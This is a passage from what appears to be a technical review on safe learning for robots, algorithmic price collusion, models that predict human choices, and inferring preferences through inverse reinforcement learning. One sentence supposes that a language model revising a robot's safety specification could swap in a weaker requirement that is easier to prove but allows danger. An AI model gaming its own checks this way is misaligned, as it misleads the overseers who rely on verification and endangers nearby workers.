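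Both types also depend on a model of the surroundings. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that current methods for keeping agents safe while they learn assume an accurate model or full knowledge of how the environment behaves, or they do not work for large problems. For example, if a wet floor doubles a robot's braking distance, a shield that uses the old distance may let the robot hit someone.

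A shield can also make the policy it protects more dangerous. Two robots protected by a central shield never crash, so both may learn to propose going every time. If engineers later remove the shield, the robots will collide immediately.

Safe policy improvement is a test for updates. The agent keeps a set of models of the world that are consistent with its data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under all of them. Suppose a robot's usual route takes 60 seconds. A shortcut takes 40 seconds when clear and 120 when blocked, so the shortcut is faster on average if it is blocked less than 25% of the time. The table gives an upper limit on the true share of the time the shortcut is blocked, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence.

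| Observations of the shortcut | Times blocked | Upper limit on share blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 37% | keep the usual route |
| 100 | 10 | 22% | take the shortcut |

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. If ten other robots learn to use the shortcut in the same week, it will be blocked more often than it was in the data. The method also compares the new policy only with the old one, so a dangerous policy can pass if the old one was just as dangerous. Delgrange adds that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems.

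Another option is to repeat the verification after every update. The agent keeps using its old policy while a copy learns in the background, and the copy takes over only after it passes verification. The verifier must finish before the next update, and both the specification and the model must still be correct. This is realistic for small networks. The leading verifiers solved each ACAS Xu problem within about two minutes, so they could run many such checks within Cursor Tab's two-hour cycle. No current verifier could check a large language model in that time.

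With several agents, the timing of updates matters. Suppose robots A and B both use the main corridor, and each learns to take a narrow shortcut. Each update passes a check that assumes the other robot still uses the corridor. If both updates take effect on the same night, the robots can meet head-on in the shortcut. The engineers can avoid this by releasing one update at a time and checking it against the policies the other robots are using at that point. If a requirement can be checked separately for each pair of robots, updating one robot out of ten means rechecking nine pairs instead of all 45.

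Monitoring is the least demanding approach. Behdin and colleagues recommend tracking performance, changes in the data and safety limits while the agent learns, with a fallback policy ready to take over. Rare failures are hard to detect before they cause serious harm. If an update raises the crash rate from 1 in 10,000 meetings to 1 in 1,000, a monitor that counts only crashes will detect nothing until the first crash, which takes 1,000 meetings on average. The fallback policy must also be safe starting from any situation in which it takes over, even if the agent's partners have changed since the policy was tested.

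Delgrange proposes combining verification with learning. As the agent learns, it builds a model of its surroundings that a model checker can read, and it estimates how accurate that model is in each area. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. But the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier marks the route as uncertified. If the surroundings change, a language model proposes new specifications and writes new models for the checker to test.

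Delgrange presents a research agenda, with no working system. Estimating accuracy is the hardest part, since the robot would have to estimate how uncertain its knowledge is of a place it has barely visited. Letting a language model revise the specification adds another risk. When a blocked corridor makes a requirement impossible to meet, the language model might replace it with one that is easier to prove because it allows something dangerous.

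### Pricing algorithms

Pricing software shows how separate learners can produce a bad result that nobody programmed. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarises a simulation, published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, in which sellers used Q-learning to set prices and could take past prices into account. Without exchanging messages, the programs learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts, which kept prices above the competitive level.

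For example, two sellers each charge a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose both sellers charge the high price until someone undercuts, then charge the low price forever. If future earnings are discounted by a factor of γ per round, keeping the price high is worth 3/(1 − γ), while undercutting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Keeping it high is at least as good whenever γ is one half or more.

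There is also evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists found that in areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The researchers could not inspect the software, and had to infer which stations used it from changes in how those stations set prices. Their findings are therefore consistent with learned collusion but don't show how the higher margins came about.

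More recent simulations suggest that the problem isn't limited to one kind of software. Hartline and colleagues cite studies in which language models also reached high prices. They also cite a 2026 study in which several kinds of program reached them much faster when they started from pre-trained policies.

Competition law in many countries forbids only explicit agreements on prices, and these programs make none. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms, and US senators introduced a bill. California's law targets pricing tools that competitors share, and New York's targets software that coordinates rents, so neither is the complete ban on algorithms that Hartline and colleagues describe. The sellers in the 2020 simulation used separate programs, so a rule against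 shared software would not have covered them.

What specification would have ruled out the high prices? The table applies five candidates to the two-seller example.

| Requirement | Does it rule out the high prices? |
|---|---|
| The sellers exchange no messages | No, because each one only needs to see the other's prices |
| Each seller's policy is a best response to the other's | No, if γ is at least one half |
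| The programs ignore past prices | Yes, because they could no longer punish a price cut |
| Neither seller has regret | Yes, because the low price would have earned 5 per round instead of 3 |
| Prices never exceed the competitive level | Yes, but someone has to know that level |

Ignoring past prices works in the example but not reliably in practice. Hartline and colleagues cite simulations in which programs too simple to learn punishments still reached high prices because of errors in their estimates.

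Regret is more promising. It needs no access to the software's inner workings, and it applies to the learning rule, so it stays meaningful as policies change. It treats the rival's prices as fixed, although the rival would have responded to a price cut. Sellers can object to this, but a competition authority has good reason to leave the response out, because expecting it is what keeps prices high. A learner can have no ordinary regret and still be led into high prices by a rival with a simple fixed strategy. Learners with no swap regret resist this manipulation, so Hartline and colleagues favour that stricter measure.

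Hartline and colleagues also argue against banning all implicit exchange of information between programs. They proved that in some games, a learner without swap regret earns more against a gradually adapting opponent than any single action could have earned. Its choices must therefore reflect useful information about the opponent, so a complete ban would rule out learners that compete properly. The researchers constructed these games for the proof and acknowledge that they may not resemble real markets. In some pricing games, gradual learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, where this kind of information has no value. The result also leaves room for limits on sharing sensitive data.

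Instead of such a ban, they suggest a statistical audit of the prices a program has set while in use, with legal protection for programs that pass. The audit measures regret, which is an average over many rounds, so customers have already paid the high prices by the time a program fails.

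## Predicting what people will do

A shield that lets a learning robot move around a worker needs a model of what she is likely to do. Predicting her actions is a separate problem from working out her goals.

A model that predicts human behaviour takes a situation and gives a probability for each thing a person might do next. Some models start from a theory of how people choose, and others copy patterns in recorded behaviour.

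### Choosing with errors

A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest value. A common way to make this more realistic is to assume that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often than cheap ones. If Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, the noisy-rationality model predicts

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum is over every action b the person could take, and β sets how reliably they pick higher-value actions. Suppose the worker can cross now or wait. The table shows how often she crosses when crossing is worth 1 more to her than waiting, and when it is worth only 0.1 more.

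| β | Crossing worth 1 more | Crossing worth 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |

Engineers can estimate β from records. If she crosses in 73 of 100 cases where the gap is 1, β is about 1. The records determine only the product of β and the gap, so a gap of 2 with a β of one half fits equally well. Both pairs of values give the same forecast, but anyone who wants to know how much she values crossing needs to know which pair is right.

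The formula's prediction also depends on how the engineers list the options. If they list two equally good places to cross as separate actions, the predicted chance that she crosses rises from 73% to 84%. A second crossing place probably wouldn't make her that much keener to cross.

### Reasoning about one another

When two people meet, the value of each person's action depends on what the other does. Behavioural game theory studies how people really act in such situations. Suppose two workers with carts meet at the aisle and have the same payoffs as the robots. If the other worker goes with probability p, going is worth 1 − 11p more than waiting.

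In a quantal response equilibrium, each person responds noisily to the other's actual behaviour, which is also noisy. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) defines this formally, along with several related models. If both workers behave alike, p has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 11p)))

With β = 1, each worker goes 21% of the time and they collide in 4.4% of rounds. With β = 5, each goes 13% of the time. As β grows, p approaches 1/11, the Nash equilibrium, where they collide in 0.8% of rounds.

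Both kinds of equilibrium assume that people predict each other correctly. Level-k reasoning drops that assumption. A level-0 person doesn't think about the other and might choose at random. A level-1 person gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 person to level 1, and so on. In the aisle, a level-0 worker goes half the time, which makes going worth 4.5 less than waiting, so a level-1 worker waits. A level-2 worker expects the other to wait and therefore goes, so two level-2 workers crash.

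Researchers often combine these ideas. The quantal cognitive hierarchy model adds noise to every level above 0 and lets a person expect a mixture of lower levels. It usually assumes the levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter. In *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, Xu (2023) estimated the distribution from data instead. This gave a better fit to a Swedish game in which players choose whole numbers and the winner is the person with the lowest number that nobody else chose.

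A neural network can predict people's choices without such assumptions. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A network trained on these decisions predicted choices better than the leading theories, which use the same level of noise and depth of reasoning for every game. The study found that both depend on the game's complexity. The study covered only first encounters, so it doesn't show what people do after months of meeting the same partner.

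### Inferring a person's type

A robot that meets the same worker repeatedly can start with a short list of behaviour types and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. Suppose an assertive worker crosses in front of a robot with probability 0.8 and a cautious one with probability 0.2. The robot starts by treating the two types as equally likely, then sees the worker cross twice and wait once. Each crossing multiplies the odds of "assertive" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wait divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4 to 1 that the worker is assertive.

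| Observation | Odds, assertive to cautious | Belief in "assertive" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Crosses | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Crosses | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Waits | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The robot then predicts a crossing next time with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, up from 50% before the three observations. This takes almost no computation.

But the true type may not be on the list. Suppose the worker crosses 40% of the time, and the robot sees 40 crossings and 60 waits. The robot then calculates odds of 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, that she is cautious. It gives her a 20% chance of crossing, half the true rate. More observations would make it more confident in the wrong answer, because Bayes' rule puts nearly all the probability on whichever listed type fits best, however badly it fits.

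If she crosses exactly half the time, both types fit her behaviour equally badly, and the robot's belief depends on luck. After 100 observations, there is a 76% chance that the robot is more than 99% sure of one type.

One remedy is to add a type with an unknown crossing rate between 0 and 1. After the 40 crossings and 60 waits, this type is about 4,300 times as likely as "cautious" if both started out equally likely, and it predicts a 40% chance of crossing. It still assumes a constant rate. If the worker crosses whenever the robot slows down and waits otherwise, the robot needs a type whose crossing rate depends on the robot's speed.

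### Average, individual and unfamiliar cases

Suppose half the workers are assertive and half are cautious. A model that predicts a 50% chance of crossing for everyone can match the group's average while being wrong about every worker. A model that has learned each worker's rate does better, until the manager moves the break room to the other side of the aisle and everyone's habits change. Accuracy on the group average therefore doesn't imply accuracy on individuals, and neither implies accuracy after conditions change.

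The simplest way to score a forecast is by how often the model's top choice is correct. If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that gives A a 60% chance and one that gives it 99% both score 60%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises this measure because it misses the natural variability in people's decisions. The usual alternative is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better. In this example, the 60% forecast scores 0.67, and the 99% forecast scores 1.85 because it gave only a 1% chance to something that happens 40% of the time.

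### Predicting chess moves

Chess offers unusually good data for imitation because the website Lichess has recorded over a billion games between people of known skill. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues used these records to build Maia, a set of nine neural networks (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). They trained each network to predict the next move, using 12 million games by players in one skill band. They then tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per band from separate games, leaving out the opening moves and moves made in a hurry.

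The best Maia network predicted 52.9% of human moves. The best version of Leela, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, matched 46.0%, and the best version of the conventional program Stockfish matched 41.1%. Weakening Stockfish by limiting how far it looks ahead did not make it play more like a human, and its strongest versions predicted best even for fairly weak players. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to the skill level it had learned from.

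This result shows a limit of noisy rationality. Whatever β is, the formula makes the highest-valued action the most likely one. If the values came from Stockfish, its most likely move would be Stockfish's move, so it would match people's moves no more often than Stockfish does. Adding noise allows for random errors, but many players make the same mistakes, and a model has to learn those from data.

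Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared Maia with its successors on 884,049 positions:

| Model | Moves predicted | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (closest skill band) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

Six years of work added 5.5 percentage points. Nobody should expect 100%, since players of equal skill choose different moves in the same position.

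These figures are averages over many players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one person's games adds 4 to 5 points for that person, but requires at least 5,000 of their games. With about 1,000, the general model is often better. A later method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games. Monroe and colleagues explain that it starts from prototype players instead of learning each new person from scratch.

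Almost every position in these tests is new to Maia, which makes the results more impressive. But the rules, the website and the style of play are the same as in training. The tests don't show how well Maia would predict moves if any of those changed, and its accuracy already falls for players well above the skill levels it was trained on.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in many tasks with one model, Centaur. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each session as text. This collection, Psych-101, includes gambling, memory and learning tasks. To make Centaur, they took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained added parameters, 0.15% of the total, to predict what each participant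 did next.

The main alternatives to it were specialised models from psychology. A typical one for gambling tasks learns a value for each option by single-round Q-learning, as the two robots in the aisle did, and chooses using the noisy-rationality formula. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, and its last column shows the score of a model that gives every option the same probability.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model | Equal chances |
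|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | 1.61 for five options |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than these models did in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared. It also predicted choices well when the story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a task gained a third option.

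The logical reasoning result is weaker than Binz and colleagues suggest. They present it as evidence that Centaur can handle an entirely new domain, and Centaur did predict people's answers better than Llama. But the questions were based on the US Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment also offered five, giving each a 20% chance would have scored slightly better than Centaur.

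### Objections to Centaur

Several critics argue that Centaur relies on patterns in earlier choices and largely ignores the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised models even when the text contained no task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the choice history was missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed, and when the instructions told it to answer "J" every time. With only the choices left, it beat them on two. It did worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so it was making some use of the text beyond the choices.

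Ordering Centaur to answer "J" is a doubtful test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the transcript shows someone who often presses another key, a good predictor should ignore the order. People also repeat or alternate their choices, so a predictor has good reason to use those patterns. The objection matters most for unfamiliar tasks, where old habits may not carry over and the instructions may be the only clue to what people will do.

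Another objection is that predicting the next choice is much easier than simulating a whole session. Suppose a person picks option 1 for 52 rounds, then notices that option 2 now pays better and picks it for the other 48. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. But if the model had to simulate the session from its own previous choices, it would never switch options.

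Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this kind of gap in Centaur. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, some simulated runs never adapted. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but the simulated participants did not. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The first comparison was with an artificial learner, so the other two are stronger evidence of how Centaur differs from people.

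Binz and colleagues had also run simulations and reported that Centaur explored much as people do in one of the same tasks. They compared total rewards and a measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how often participants chose the better option over the rounds.

Centaur also lacks some human limits. Science (2025) reported that critics pointed out that it recalled more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. A robot relying on such a model might assume that a worker remembers a second robot behind her when she has forgotten it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that successful prediction doesn't explain how people think. That is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but a less serious one to using it for forecasting.

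### Newer tests and a much smaller model

Members of the Centaur team have since answered some of these points. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. The extra training improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 tasks that were absent from Centaur's training data. This supports the claim that Centaur learned something that carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't address the problem with simulated sessions.

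*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) did test simulations, using a new model called CORE. It has six layers of memory and only 452,608 parameters. Each layer compares its current input with what its memory retrieves for that input, then stores the difference, and older memories fade. Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7 million choices from 137 experiments.

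On new sessions of those experiments, CORE's negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur, and CORE did better in 47 of 62 studies. CORE had an advantage because it had trained on other sessions of all these experiments. Binz and Schulz do not report retraining Centaur on the same data, but they did train a standard transformer on it, and CORE did better than that transformer in all 62 studies.

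They then let CORE run on its own choices and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. CORE reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of the 12 about language and social judgement. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the language and social tasks depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, which was not in CORE's training data. A version with a single memory layer reproduced only 22 effects.

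In a warehouse, a small model trained on the right task can predict what people will do very accurately, but it has no general knowledge to draw on when something new happens. A large language model has that knowledge but may not use it the way people do.

### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers skip the special training and ask a general language model to play the participant. They give it a short description of a person, including age and political views, and ask how that person would respond. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that people call the results "silicon samples". The method appeals to researchers because they can try many versions of a study quickly and include groups that are hard to recruit.

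These simulations often get the direction of an effect right. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the simulations are much worse at predicting the effect's size, because simulated people give answers that are too alike. Experimenters usually report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages differ by half a point and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. If simulated people produce the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 2, which is four times too large.

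The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant seems to make it worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared models from three open-weight families before and after this training, and the assistants predicted people less accurately in almost every comparison. The average drop was small, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations.

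Binz and colleagues found that giving the models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, where these were available, did little to help predict what that person would do. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Such descriptions may still make a simulated crowd look more realistic.

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from models trained for it. Ye and colleagues trained one, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Individual answers from the experiments were rarely public, so they created artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. They then compared Chiron with leading general models:

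| Test | Chiron | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers predicted, 29 domains | 50.4% | 39.3–41.8% |
| Average error in Cohen's d, 25 effects | 0.22 | 1.25–3.90 |

Chiron also predicted the direction correctly for 38 of 42 effects. An average error of 0.22 is still large, since many real effects in psychology are about that size. Chiron predicted only half of individual answers, even when given other answers or writing by the same person. The test experiments were not in Chiron's special training, but they came from the same kind of research as the training experiments, and the underlying language model's training data may already have included descriptions of the results.

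Simulated people can also supplement real ones. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) offers guidelines for using them to get more out of a survey budget. Suppose engineers ask 100 workers whether they would cross in front of a robot that has slowed down, and 40% say yes. A language model simulates the same 100 workers and gets 55%, which is 15 points too high. It then simulates 10,000 more workers from the same population and gets 50%. Subtracting the 15 points gives an estimate of 35%.

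How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its answers correlate with the real ones at ρ, and the engineers weight the correction in the best way, n real respondents give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) would without the model. With ρ = 0.8, 100 workers are equivalent to 278. With ρ = 0.39, the average correlation Ye and colleagues report between Chiron's psychological scores and people's own, they are equivalent to only 118. If the model predicts the average correctly but not the differences between workers, ρ is zero and the simulated workers add nothing.

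The correction also applies only to the question and conditions the real workers faced. If they answered before the robots arrived, the correction can't show how they will behave after a month of robots stopping for them.

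## Inferring what people want from what they do

A robot may correctly predict that a worker will take the long way round without knowing whether she dislikes robots or enjoys the walk. It needs to know her reason in order to help her, or to predict what she will do once the robots move elsewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning are closely related ways to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Both start with an assumption about how people choose, then look for the goals that make the observed choices likely.

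### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual order, starting with recorded behaviour and finding a reward function that would explain it. In 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed looking for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Most later methods assume noisy rationality instead. They choose the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions a in situations s as probable as possible:

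θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

Suppose the worker can reach the packing station through the aisle in 20 seconds, passing close to a robot, or take a 30-second detour. Each second costs her 0.1. The robot considers two possible goals, with β = 1:

| Her goal | Value of aisle | Value of detour | Chance she takes the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | −2 | −3 | 73% |
| Save time, but avoid robots (passing one costs 2) | −4 | −3 | 27% |

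Each detour multiplies the odds that she wants to avoid robots by about 2.7, and each trip through the aisle divides them by the same amount. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the odds are about 20 to 1 after four detours and one trip through the aisle.

If the robot leaves the aisle, a model that copied her habits would still predict a detour 80% of the time, but a model based on either goal would predict that she will use the aisle 73% of the time. Goals are worth inferring because we can still use them to predict behaviour after conditions change.

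### Inferring where a driver is going

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, apply inverse planning to traffic. Their system, IGP2, estimates where each nearby car is heading in four steps:

1. List the car's possible goals, such as the road exits in view.
2. For each goal, plan the best route from where the car first appeared, and calculate its reward r̂. The reward depends on travel time, comfort and distance from the car in front.
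3. Plan the best route that begins with what the car has actually done so far, and calculate its reward r̄.
4. Multiply the goal's initial probability by exp(β(r̄ − r̂)), with β = 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a car on a roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. This reduces its reward by 3 units if it is staying on the roundabout, but by only 0.2 if it is taking the next exit. The likelihood of this manoeuvre is 0.05 if the car is staying and 0.82 if it is leaving, so if both goals were equally likely at first, the chance that the car is leaving is now 94%.

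IGP2 then chooses its own manoeuvre by simulating 30 possible futures, drawing the other cars' goals at random according to these probabilities. It completed a roundabout scenario in 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.9 for a cautious program that always waited for traffic with priority to pass. In a scenario that involved merging into dense traffic, IGP2 took 10.8 seconds and the cautious program took 16.8.

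A version that considered only the most likely goal was sometimes faster. But when the researchers made another car slow down and then suddenly accelerate, that version had collisions in 2–3% of runs, while the full system had none.

All these tests took place in simulation, and the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to explain their behaviour. The results therefore don't show how well it would explain the behaviour of real drivers. Albrecht and colleagues leave human irrationality to future work.

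Ahmed and colleagues describe an extension that also considers what other drivers can see. If a car brakes for no visible reason, its driver may have an unusual goal or may have seen a pedestrian hidden from the driverless car. The extension estimates how likely a hidden object is, which reduced collisions in simulation.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Even unlimited records of someone's behaviour usually fit more than one reward function. If the only assumption is that the person acts optimally, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

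Other cases are less obvious. Suppose the worker gains 9 on entering the aisle and loses 10 on leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two amounts cancel. Nothing she does could reveal whether her reward function includes them. The general form, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

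Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by any combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

If a person is noisily rational and the robot's model of her is correct, the reward function the robot infers will rank all policies as hers does. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals less, because her behaviour shows which option is best but not how the others compare.

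This ranking may not hold if the environment changes. If crossing the aisle now takes two steps, the loss of 10 counts as 8.1, so each crossing brings a gain of 0.9 under one reward function and nothing under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward function still leads to the right policy after such a change.

The strength of a preference is also ambiguous, because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the value gap. A gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 1 with β = 2 both give an 88% chance of choosing the higher-valued option.

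A wrong β matters when the robot weighs the worker's interests against something else, though it does not change the order in which the robot ranks her options. Suppose letting her go first is 1.5 worse for the warehouse, measured on the same scale. Letting her go first is then worthwhile if it is worth 2 to her, but not if it is worth 1.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

So far, the robot has known how people turn goals into actions, except for the value of β. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it doesn't know this. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. Their argument runs as follows:

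1. A person's policy π is the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R, so p(R) = π.
2. Observation can reveal π at most. It never shows p or R separately.
3. For every R, some planner produces π, for instance one that ignores R. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function.
4. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, here the pair (p, R) that the shortest computer program can describe.
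5. Any program that describes a fitting pair can produce π with one more short instruction, "apply p to R". So no fitting pair is much simpler than π itself.
6. A few short instructions can turn π into an absurd pair that also fits. Absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
7. A realistic pair has to describe people's many biases in detail, so it is more complex.

It follows that a preference for simplicity favours absurd explanations over realistic ones. The paper gives three absurd pairs, which would explain a worker's behaviour like this:

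| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all goals | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Picks whatever pays most right now | 1 for whatever she does | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks whatever pays least right now | −1 for whatever she does | She hates everything she does |

The seventh premise is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include details like this. They also note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

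A related result holds without that premise. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a worker who sensibly avoids robots from one who wants to be near them but always does the opposite of what she wants.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic pair is the shortest. But it works for any language that needs only a little code for steps such as reversing a sign, as ordinary languages do.

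All these pairs predict the same actions, so the choice between them doesn't affect forecasts of her behaviour. The choice does matter for a robot meant to help her, because opposite goals require opposite kinds of help.

### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as sensible reasoning, and no observation could establish them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that the worker generally tries to get what she wants rules out the reversed pair. This assumption adds no data, and if it is wrong, the inference will be wrong too.

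The assumptions can include specific biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a study in which inference was more accurate for a person whose type of irrationality was known than for a perfectly rational person. It also cites an attempt to learn people's biases from data, which proved difficult without prior knowledge.

Another answer is to use several kinds of feedback, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, suggest might help. For example, engineers could ask the worker whether she wants the robots to hurry or keep their distance. Her answer can cover situations she has never been in, but the robots still need a model of how people answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people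 say about their own values. Her answers are also behaviour, so the reversed pair can explain them too, by treating her as someone who says, as well as does, the opposite of what she wants.

Observing people in varied environments helps resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the aisle, the two amounts cancelled when crossing took one step but not when it took two. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a constant always remains undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. Both results assume a noisily rational person whose goals are the same in each environment. More environments don't resolve the problem raised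 by Armstrong and Mindermann, since a planner that ignores goals can fit behaviour in any number of them.

Assistance games make uncertainty about the person's goals part of the assistant's task. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines one as a Markov game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that depends on parameters only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of parameter values and updates these probabilities as it observes her.

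An assistant that can ask questions has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Suppose a robot can hurry past the worker or hold back. Hurrying is worth 1 if she wants speed and −3 if she wants distance, while holding back is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, and she answers truthfully.

| Chance she wants speed | Hurry | Hold back | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 0 | −0.1 | Hold back |
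| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Ask first |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | Hurry |

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to seek evidence about what the person wants. The game still assumes that the person's real goal is among those the robot considers, and that the robot knows how someone with each goal would act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action depends on the policy it assumes the person is following. If it assumes the wrong policy, it could become 95% sure of the wrong goal and stop asking.

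Most earlier work on assistance games considered about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient algorithms with regret guarantees. However, these algorithms set the person's policy as well as the assistant's, and real people may not follow the policy set for them.

### When a small error in the human model matters

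Every human model is at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result about what follows from that.

The pessimistic result covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goal is far from the inferred one. For example, drivers with one goal might be a billion times as likely as the model assumes to steer within a tiny range around 12.31 degrees. The range is so narrow that their overall behaviour still almost matches the model. But a recorded angle of 12.31 degrees is then strong evidence for that goal, and the model does not account for this. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

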